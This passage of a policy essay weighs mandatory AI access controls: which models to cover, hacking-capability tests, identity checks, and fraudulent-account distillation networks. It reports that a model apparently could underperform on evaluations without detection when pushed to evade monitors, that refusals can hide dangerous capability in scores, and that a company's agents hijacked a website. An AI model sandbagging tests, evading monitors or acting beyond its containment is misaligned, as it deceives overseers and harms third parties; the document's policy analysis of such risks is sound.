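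A voluntary pledge also covers only those who sign it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the September meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft did endorse the Paris call for AI safety and security, a French-led declaration of November 2026, as did Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Meta, which had signed in Washington, had not signed the Paris call when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the declaration's content, but he told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work".

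### Who wants a law

OpenAI has changed its position on regulation. In March 2025, Axios (2025) said the top AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to seeking policies that would help them grow and beat China. On 9 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Lehane, 2026).

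He asked for common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear incident reporting. He did not ask Congress to make providers check their customers or reserve dangerous functions for approved customers. Of the four California bills he endorsed that day, one would make companion chatbots check users' ages, and another would make sellers of synthetic DNA follow federal screening standards. His statement therefore supports legal requirements in general, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI wants a legal minimum for access controls.

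Anthropic says in its policy that third-party oversight of all relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He signed the White House accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Williams and Freund think that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, because if no developer can safely act alone, only a common rule will solve the problem.

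In September 2026, more than 20 political leaders, including those of Australia, Canada and Germany, went further than the accord and called for mandatory testing before deployment, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

The Trump administration has mostly resisted new requirements for AI developers. Its June 2026 executive order on advanced models asked for about a month of government access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that Trump had delayed the stricter version after the industry and David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, objected. On 14 September Trump dismissed the AI leaders' calls for a slowdown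 and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

The administration does intervene, however. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and in July Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. It seems to object to standing legal duties rather than to government pressure itself.

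### The case against compulsion

Opponents can accept that the harm falls on outsiders and still reject a mandate as the remedy. A provider already has reasons to be careful if carelessness would mean compensating the airline, paying higher insurance premiums and explaining itself to customers. The payoff table supports this argument, because a large enough bill makes strict controls profitable without any rule about passports or filters. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that documented and audited safety processes would help courts distinguish recklessness from an accident.

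Liability works only if the victim can trace the harm to the provider. An airline that suffers a break-in usually cannot tell which model the attacker used or what the model contributed. The provider's logs might show this, but the provider may have deleted them by the time the airline discovers the break-in. A company also cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and insurers have little experience to draw on in pricing that risk. Liability is therefore a better substitute for access rules in ordinary cybercrime than in an engineered epidemic. A legislature could strengthen liability without dictating controls, for example by requiring providers to keep logs longer.

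Reputation has similar limits, because customers and investors can punish only the failures they know about. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, so both had good reason to avoid a scandal. Yet The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI officials kept quiet for weeks after learning that the company's agents had hijacked a German website. That was a failure of containment rather than access control, but it shows how long a company can delay the bad publicity that is supposed to discipline it.

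Opponents also warn that fixed rules become outdated. Anthropic's revisions to its own policy support their argument. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic had issued four more versions by 8 July. A statute that fixed the details in February might have been out of date by summer. The Cato Institute praises the accord because it lets companies adapt their controls and choose their own auditors without a government licensing scheme.

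But a company that can strengthen its policy in a few weeks can weaken it just as fast, as the end of the pause pledge showed. A legislature can get some of the same flexibility by putting the duty in the statute and leaving the technical details to a body that can revise them. If that body is too slow, companies could be left following an obsolete checklist while attackers change their methods.

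Critics close to the White House argue that OpenAI and Anthropic favour rules that large companies can afford and their rivals cannot, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, similarly observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Trump, by contrast, suggested that strongly implemented regulation would bankrupt the industry's leaders. The same rule could hardly both favour the leaders and bankrupt them, so the strength of either objection depends on how much the rule costs to follow.

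Access controls favour large providers, which can spread the cost of identity checks, reviewers and round-the-clock monitoring over millions of customers in a way that a start-up cannot. OpenAI may still be right that rules are needed, but its self-interest is a good reason to examine which ones it proposes and which it leaves out.

Lehane would confine the duties to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build the most capable models and spare start-ups and small developers. This would reduce the harm to competition, but an attacker needs only one capable model with weak checks, and a small company may sell it. If the exemption depends on a company's size, the law would not cover that seller. Basing the exemption on what the model can do would bring the seller under the law, but a small company with a dangerous model would then have to pay for the same checks as OpenAI.

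## Choosing the models and functions to cover

A law that covers models based on their capabilities, regardless of who makes them, needs a way to determine those capabilities. Drafters can choose among four triggers, or facts that bring a legal duty into force: the amount of computation used in training, the developer's revenue, the model's measured capabilities, and designation by a public agency.

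A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. A company with $40 million in yearly revenue makes a small model, Wren, by distilling a much larger one. Training takes 2 × 10^24 operations. Wren is about as good at hacking as GLM 5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and the company sells access to it through an API.

### Training compute

California's law on frontier models covers those trained with more than 10^26 operations (simple calculations such as additions or multiplications), according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to reach that total. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that operations used for later fine-tuning and other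 material changes also count, so a developer cannot avoid the law by training one model in stages.

This trigger is attractive because a developer can work out the total before training starts, long before anyone can test the finished model. It also covers the most expensive training runs, which few companies can afford.

But California's compute threshold misses a lot. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3.3 × 10^24 operations and cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5. On that estimate, GPT-5 falls a third short of the threshold. The threshold will also catch more models as computing gets cheaper. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, though many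 of those may be unremarkable by then.

Training Wren took only 2 per cent of the threshold number of operations, so the threshold does not cover it. Most of the computation went into training the larger model from which Wren was distilled, and it counts towards that model's total. New York's legislature originally included distilled models in its law, but amendments in March 2026 removed them, according to Maldonado.

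Distillation is one of several ways to avoid a threshold based on training computation. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used in its original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Ansari adds that a developer can train a smaller model and spend more computation on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. The training total does not include this extra computation.

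A developer could also hide a large run by spreading it over many sites. The simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* found that 101 clusters, each too small to fall under a proposed monitoring scheme, could match the training compute of GPT-4. With an ordinary 100-megabit connection, a distributed run of 10^25 operations would cost about three times as much as the same run at a single site. The simulation extrapolates from published results on smaller runs, and nobody has demonstrated this at full scale.

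California's technology department must review the act's definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to National Law Review. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the act recommends future safety legislation that does not rely on computing power alone. Toh and Jain would still let a large training run put a model in a stricter class, but models trained with less compute could also be put there on other grounds.

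### Developer revenue

California places its heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This spares smaller firms the cost of those duties, and counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding them by moving its model into a subsidiary.

But revenue is a poor guide to danger, and not a very good guide to resources. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 but a market value of $65 billion by July 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. The assessment also reports that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, the company would first pass $500 million in 2028, and the heavier duties would begin in 2029.

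Wren's maker, with $40 million in revenue, also falls below the threshold, as would a laboratory that is funded by investors and sells almost nothing. A developer near the threshold could stay under it by licensing its model to an unrelated company, which would then collect most of the revenue.

Borrowing California's definitions for an access rule would create another gap. California's and New York's laws bind only developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But when a cloud company hosts an open-weight model that someone else trained, the cloud company decides who gets an account. An access rule therefore has to cover the company that runs the model for customers, even if it didn't train the model.

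### Measured capability

A capability trigger could cover Wren regardless of its training cost, but only if the law uses a suitable test and sets the threshold score low enough.

One of the most demanding public tests of hacking is a simulated attack that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls "The Last Ones". The model starts with a foothold in a company network of about 20 machines. It must scout the network, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it can take data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the original tests gave models standard hacking tools, grouped the steps into nine milestones and allowed up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt.

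The figures below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The lower figure for GPT-5.5 is from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

| Model | Attempts that finished all 32 steps | Other progress |
|---|---|---|
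| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in a later report | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Also finished a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GLM 5.2 | None reported | Kept pace with Opus 4.6 to step 11, then stalled |

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. The simulated network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so completing the attack does not prove that a model could breach a well-defended network such as a bank's. A model that fails the test may still be dangerous, because results were improving up to the 100-million-token limit and an attacker can pay for more tokens.

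If a law covered any model that finished the attack in at least five out of ten attempts, it would cover the newer version of Mythos Preview but not the first, although both had the same name. The law would therefore have to require a new test after each substantial update. Chance would also affect the results, since a model that finishes the attack 40 per cent of the time in the long run would still reach five out of ten in about 37 per cent of ten-attempt tests.

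Whether the law covers Wren would depend on which test the drafter picked. Wren, performing like GLM 5.2, would finish no attempts at the broader test, so a threshold based on that test would not cover it. A threshold based on AISI's narrower tasks, which test single skills such as finding a flaw in a program, would. On those tasks, GLM 5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, including tasks that usually call for ten years' experience.

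Tests also become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks every time, even with a small token allowance, so those tasks can no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another. This is another reason to leave technical details such as the choice of tests to a body that can revise them.

Small developers could probably afford the computing. AISI puts one 100-million-token attempt with GLM 5.2 at about $46, so ten would cost under $500. The larger expense is the experts who build the simulated networks and interpret the results, and a public institute could supply those experts.

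### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

OpenAI already sorts its models by measured ability, with two levels for cyber, High and Critical. Under OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level, and the system card confirmed the rating on 3 September.

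OpenAI based the decision partly on supervised trials in which its experts could not give Astra any ideas. After 29 hours, the model broke into a widely used browser that lacked some of its usual protections. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

The outside testing company Irregular reached a more cautious result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may have tested different systems or understood "hardened" differently. Given this doubt, OpenAI chose the stricter level. A developer that faced expensive legal duties at that level could have used the same evidence to justify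 a less strict one, and a court would have to decide how many systems count as "many".

Developers could also manipulate the score itself. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly, below the 80 per cent that OpenAI uses as a warning line. But Astra had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 per cent. Regulators who tested only the public version could therefore classify a dangerous model as weak because it refuses questions. They would need to test a version without trained refusals, and even that might not be enough, because Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

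Toh and Jain list three possible judges. Developers can assess themselves quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Regulators can set legal thresholds, but these are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer the third, an independent body that certifies each model against published tests. The disagreement over Astra supports their preference, though an independent body would still need the developer's cooperation to see the unrestricted model.

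### What the biology evidence can support

In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches the Critical level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without people. Anthropic similarly has one threshold, CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for novel ones.

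OpenAI placed Astra at High as a precaution because the model passed the warning line on three of four question-based tests. On 322 virology problems, Astra scored 56 per cent, while 36 human virologists averaged 22 per cent. Such scores do not show whether a beginner using the model can keep a cell culture alive.

A randomised trial of 153 novices in a biology laboratory, published in February 2026, tested this more directly and found no significant benefit from mid-2025 AI models. The result is a good reason not to treat high scores on written questions as proof of practical danger, and it weakens the case for a trigger based on those scores alone.

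The trial does not establish whether later models would help novices. The models it tested were more than a year old by the autumn of 2026, and an ability missing in one generation may appear in the next. The trial was also small enough to miss a real effect. If a tenth of unaided novices succeeded at a task, the models would have to raise that share to about 27 per cent for a trial of 153 people in two equal groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting their help. A smaller improvement could still matter a great deal if the task were a step towards a weapon.

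The trial also involved only novices, so it provides evidence about High and CB-1 but little about expert teams working on something new. To assess what a model could do for such teams, OpenAI relies on proxy tests, such as predicting which changes to a protein will affect how it works. Astra stayed below the Critical threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

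A legislator therefore has to act on incomplete evidence in biology. OpenAI assumes for now that its model is at the High level and accepts that further laboratory studies may overturn this. That approach is reasonable for classifiers that affect few users, but it would be harder to defend as the basis for checking every user's identity.

### Designation by an agency

An agency with the power to designate models can bring a particular one under the law. The European Commission can do this case by case for models below its compute threshold, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?*. The Commission could designate Wren for its hacking skill, regardless of the training cost or the company's revenue.

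The agency first has to know that Wren exists. AISI compared two open-weight models, which it chose because they seemed likely to lead the field. A little-known distilled model might attract attention only after someone had misused it. CAISI's assessment of GLM 5.2 is dated 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release. That was fast, but anyone could have downloaded the weights by then. Designation works better for Wren because it stays on its maker's servers.

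A developer could try to avoid designation by publishing the weights quickly or by giving the agency a weaker version to test. It could also sue, and a company singled out by an agency has more reason to do so than one covered by a general rule. Officials could abuse the power to designate by naming a company they dislike and sparing one they favour. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit such abuse but slow the agency down.

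The triggers have different enough weaknesses that combining them makes sense. Ansari would keep compute thresholds as a first screen, and Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. A law could require testing before release for models above a compute line, impose access controls on any model that reaches a capability threshold, and let an agency order tests of models below the line. Under such a law, Wren would still be on sale until the agency noticed it. A small provider's revenue could then determine how much help it gets with the cost, rather than whether it has to check its customers.

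### The whole model or only some functions

Once a law covers a model, it can restrict the whole model or only named functions, such as writing attack code. A teacher who uses Astra to plan lessons would have to prove who she is before asking anything if the law restricted the whole model, but she would probably never notice a rule that restricted only named functions.

Toh and Jain's proposal covers whole systems. It rates each one on capability, autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest rating decides the tier. A system for operational use in aviation would always be in the top tier, open only to vetted organisations. That tier would include a powerful agent that controls aircraft, but also a modest program that rearranges crew schedules.

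Whole-model coverage has an advantage when nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to do. AISI sees hacking skill increasingly emerging as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A legislature that lists the functions to cover will miss any it hasn't anticipated. Whole-model coverage also doesn't depend on a classifier recognising a dangerous request, and it offers some protection against distillation.

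The drawback is the burden on users like the teacher. A drafter can reduce it by setting the coverage of each duty separately. Secure logins and protected keys benefit her too, so they can apply to the whole model. Vetting a customer's employer and purpose makes more sense for the functions that could do serious harm.

### Why finding flaws is hard to classify

Function-level coverage requires a boundary between permitted and restricted help. CAISI's tests of GLM 5.2 show that a rule against "malicious requests" would mostly have stopped people who stated their intentions. The model refused most of the 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a browser component with no malicious purpose stated.

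A drafter could instead restrict a stage of the work. Someone who examines a program may find a flaw, confirm it by making the program crash, write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to take control), and then run the exploit against somebody else's computer. Each possible boundary has a cost:

- **Finding the flaw.** This would stop attackers early, but it would also stop every software company that wants to repair its own code.
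- **Writing the exploit.** Most programmers never need one. Security teams do, because a working exploit shows which of a hundred flaws to fix first, and testers use exploits to check whether a repair holds.
- **Running it against another system.** This comes closest to the crime, but companies pay outsiders to attack their networks, and a model cannot easily tell whether the owner has agreed.

The second boundary looks the most practical because it does not restrict ordinary repair work. Finding flaws would still carry risk, since a skilled criminal can write an exploit from a description of the flaw. As models improve, they also move from one stage to the next without further instructions. In OpenAI's browser trial, Astra found the flaws and built the attack in one continuous effort. OpenAI then asked it to write reports and repairs for the browser's makers.

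Biology has the same difficulty. OpenAI tests whether a model can predict which variants of a virus's shell will assemble properly. This skill could save time in designing viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells, but OpenAI treats it as a warning sign because it could also help with dangerous designs. The calculation is identical in both cases, so a rule that permits one use and forbids the other has to depend on who is asking.

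## Checking who the customer is

AI providers can adapt customer due diligence, the checks that banks have run on their customers for decades. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes how AI companies could do this by verifying who the customer is, asking what they plan to do, working out what suspicious use would look like, and reporting such use.

### The steps of a check

Suppose Marta and a partner own a small security firm, and she applies for a model's restricted hacking functions.

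The provider starts by collecting evidence of who the customer is. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, define three levels of identity assurance, and NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* give the details. NIST grades evidence as fair, strong or superior. An employee card is usually fair and a driving licence strong. Superior evidence carries a digital signature that a computer can verify, as the chip in a modern passport does.

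The provider then validates the evidence by checking that the document is genuine and its contents are accurate. Software or a trained person can examine the security features. The provider also compares Marta's details with an official or other credible record. If it photographs her passport without checking the chip's signature, NIST counts the passport only as "strong" evidence.

A genuine passport may belong to someone else, so the provider has to check that the applicant is its holder. It can compare Marta's face with the photograph, or post a code to an address it has confirmed independently. NIST says posting codes is a reasonable deterrent to people trying to use false identities in bulk, although a relative could intercept the letter.

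| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One item of any grade | One superior item, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair | Same as level 2 |
| Setting | Remote or in person | Remote or in person | In person, or at a supervised kiosk |
| Link to the applicant | Proof that one item is hers, for example by returning a code | For remote checks, proof that every item is hers | A face or other biometric comparison, with a sample kept on file |

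Level 3 would be impractical for a chat service with millions of users around the world. It might be reasonable for a few hundred laboratories that want help with dangerous pathogens, since their staff could visit an office once.

Once the provider has confirmed Marta's identity, it also has to check her firm. A registration number shows that a company exists but not who controls it, and a shell company can have valid registration papers. Anthropic accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of using an undisclosed shell company to run a service that sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. American banks generally have to identify anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a company that opens an account, as well as one person who runs it. Five partners with 20 per cent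 each would all fall below the ownership threshold.

Next, the provider compares Marta, her partner and the firm with lists of sanctioned people and organisations. This check is quick and cheap, but it finds only people who are already on a list and still use the name recorded there. The two Hunan undergraduates in Anthropic's espionage case would probably not have matched any entry.

The provider also asks what Marta wants the functions for. She says she tests clients' networks with their permission, and could show a contract to prove it. An attacker could write the same answer, though the provider can later compare it with what he does. OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of the application for its vetted cyber scheme, makes a false answer a material breach of contract. If someone misuses their approved credentials, most customers must also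 cover other people's claims against OpenAI, without the usual limit on liability. That clause should make Marta careful about which employees get access, but a spy agency has little reason to fear it.

Finally, the facts may change after approval. Marta could sell the firm or hire someone with a criminal past. OpenAI requires customers in the scheme to report material changes, but someone who has bought a firm to get its access will not report the purchase. The provider therefore needs to check again without relying on the customer's report, for example when the firm changes owner or country, or on a fixed renewal date.

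### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for now

Neither company asks every customer for identification. Anthropic may ask for it when customers try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine integrity checks, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. These customers need the same documents as applicants to its scheme for security professionals. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported in June that an Anthropic spokesperson had described a narrower use, letting a small number of people with flagged accounts prove their identity as part of an appeal.

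OpenAI may require identity verification, business verification or both before a customer can use some products or models. Its business check involves more than a registration number. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists comparisons with official business or tax records, risk screening, and questions about the organisation's activities or intended use. Neither company's published list includes a question about who owns the business, though OpenAI may request documents that would show it. For individual members of its cyber scheme, OpenAI also considers signals such as device health, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

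Some adults have to show ID on ChatGPT to prove their age. According to *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, OpenAI uses a model to guess users' ages from their behaviour, and adults it mistakes for minors can correct the error with an ID document and a selfie. This check has little to do with misuse of dangerous functions.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims on its help page to meet a NIST level. A driving licence and a selfie would supply enough evidence for level 1 but not for level 2, which requires a second item unless the first is rated "superior". A passport alone could be enough for level 2 if the checking company verified its chip. Both companies refuse digital driving licences, although NIST accepts such credentials as some of the best evidence when a provider can verify their signatures. Perhaps their systems cannot verify signatures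 and would have to rely on the picture on a phone screen, which would be easy to fake.

Both companies use the same outside firm, Persona, to run identity checks, so neither has to build its own system. However, a trick that fools Persona may work at both companies. Sharing a provider also puts many people's documents in one place, where a leak could expose them.

An OpenAI customer who fails an identity check keeps their existing access, but staff cannot manually override the result. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer blamed a failed check on software that misread the language of a document, and learned that no retry was possible. OpenAI's current instructions allow retries in some cases.

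An Anthropic customer can lose the whole account. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* cites a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, where Claude is available, who said that Anthropic suspended his account immediately after he verified his passport. The reason is unclear, and Anthropic may have had evidence against him that he did not mention. If the reason was his nationality, the check served to restrict access by nationality, a use that became prominent with the government's order of June 2026.

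### Evidence from banks, shell companies and DNA sellers

Banking, company formation and the sale of synthetic DNA are closer comparisons for AI misuse than web encryption is, because the customer may be the attacker. The evidence from these three fields is less encouraging than the evidence from web encryption.

Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* notes that American banks have to report every cash transaction above $10,000. They also have to check who their customers are, and similar rules apply in most of the world. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze much less than 1 per cent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, probably around 0.2 per cent. In a 2020 article, the policy researcher Ronald Pol put the effect of anti-money-laundering policy on criminal finances at less than 0.1 per cent.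 He also calculated that businesses spent more than a hundred times as much on compliance as governments recovered.

These estimates rest on rough guesses about how much criminal money exists. They also count only the money that authorities recovered, leaving out the crimes people abandoned because they could not open an account and the fees criminals paid to launderers. Bank checks could therefore be a useful deterrent even if authorities recover very little criminal money. But the recovery figures do not show that customer checks work, so anyone who cites banking as proof needs other evidence.

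Bank records can also help investigators stop a crime in progress, which AI records may not do. A money launderer needs his account until the money has passed through it, so an investigator who traces the account in time can freeze what is left. A hacker no longer needs his account once he has the attack code, though the record could still help the police find him if he gave his real name.

*Global Shell Games* (2012) tested whether firms that sell shell companies check who their customers are. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers who wanted to set up a company without revealing who owned it. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that form companies, in more than 180 countries. International standards called for such firms to identify the real owner. In 48 per cent of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification,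 and in 22 per cent they did not ask for any identity document.

The researchers randomly varied the emails to see what would change the firms' answers. Citing the rules did not make firms more likely to follow them, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering extra money for confidentiality made firms less likely to demand certified documents. Firms in tax havens, which had been under strong international pressure, followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

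A criminal needs only one willing seller. If each reply independently had a 22 per cent chance of requiring no documents, someone who received ten replies would have about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one firm that required none. The experiment stopped before any purchase, so some firms might have asked for documents later. It is also more than a decade old, and many governments have since tightened their rules. The method is still useful for AI, because a regulator could send people with false papers to apply for restricted functions and learn more from the results than from a provider's description of its own process.

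Companies that make synthetic DNA check the customer and compare the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. A suspicious sequence usually prompts a closer look at the customer. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported a test, carried out with the FBI's approval, in which they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six filled the orders. Screening was largely voluntary, so the test showed what companies did without a strong legal duty to screen. Even with such a duty, a company would not take a closer look at the customer if the sequence check found nothing.

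AI tools can make the sequence check harder. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and other organisations used protein-design software to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins. The screening programs that suppliers use missed many of the corresponding DNA sequences. After developers updated them, the programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the versions judged most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they could not say how many of the versions still missed would have been harmful.

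The quick repair suggests that providers should keep testing their filters. The 3 per cent that still got through are a reason to check who the customer is even when an order looks harmless. An AI provider that asks for identification only after a classifier flags a request has the same weakness as the DNA suppliers, because an attacker who gets past the classifier also avoids the identity check.

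DNA suppliers have one practical advantage over AI companies. They have to ship to a physical address, and a large order to a rented flat might look odd. An AI model's answers can go to a relay anywhere in the world.

### False accounts and resellers

People can get around customer checks on an AI service by using fraudulent accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 such accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

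Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services, which hold accounts and pass other people's requests through them. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers and replaced accounts that Anthropic closed. The names on the accounts would have been of little help in identifying the developers. Anthropic says it identified them from network addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases information from other companies.

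After these discoveries, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that such networks most often exploited. Larger campaigns followed. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Anthropic attributed another 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, which relied on 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Free Press Journal. This shows that users can switch to other sign-up routes when a provider strengthens checks on only some of them. It doesn't show what universal identity checks would do, because the new checks covered only a few routes.

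Checking only heavy users could miss many of these accounts. Those in the February case averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, while those that Anthropic linked to Alibaba averaged roughly 43,000. A threshold of 10,000 exchanges could have caught many of the accounts linked to Alibaba but missed most of the earlier ones. Once the threshold became known, an operator could stay below it by opening more accounts.

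No check on account holders could identify the people who used Claude through Moonshot. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly sent Claude some of the questions people typed into its chatbot, Kimi, and presented Claude's answers as its own. These people did not know that Anthropic would receive their questions.

These accusations come from a competitor. The three developers named in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to the later claim. Other sources offer some support. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* named six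 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba.

The security firm Team Cymru has independent evidence of the proxy trade. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) reports that the firm found more than 80,000 relay servers that help people in China reach American models. Most run one of two programs that anybody can download. The programs pool several accounts and give each user a separate key, so the AI provider sees only the relay. One project's sponsors include 15 sellers of model access and two sellers of accounts. Team Cymru could not read the traffic, so it could not tell whether customers were distilling models or doing ordinary programming.

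Many users of these relays may just want a good model that they cannot buy legally or cheaply. Their ordinary requests make attackers harder to spot, and their payments keep the relays in business. A strict check could therefore make attackers even harder to find if it drove more harmless customers to the relays.

Some resellers depend on accounts that cost almost nothing to open. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that exploited free credits, such as $100 for new accounts at Amazon's cloud business, and sold access at 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. The service would therefore earn $5 to $15 from each $100 of credit. It would lose money if every account that received free credit required a different person's verified identity and a stolen identity cost more than $15.

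OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organisation. Under such a rule, a network of 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 identities. At an invented price of $50 each, these would cost $1 million, which a company training a leading model could afford. Identity checks are therefore better at ruining small resellers than at stopping a determined competitor. In Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says the problem is very hard to stop completely but worth slowing down.

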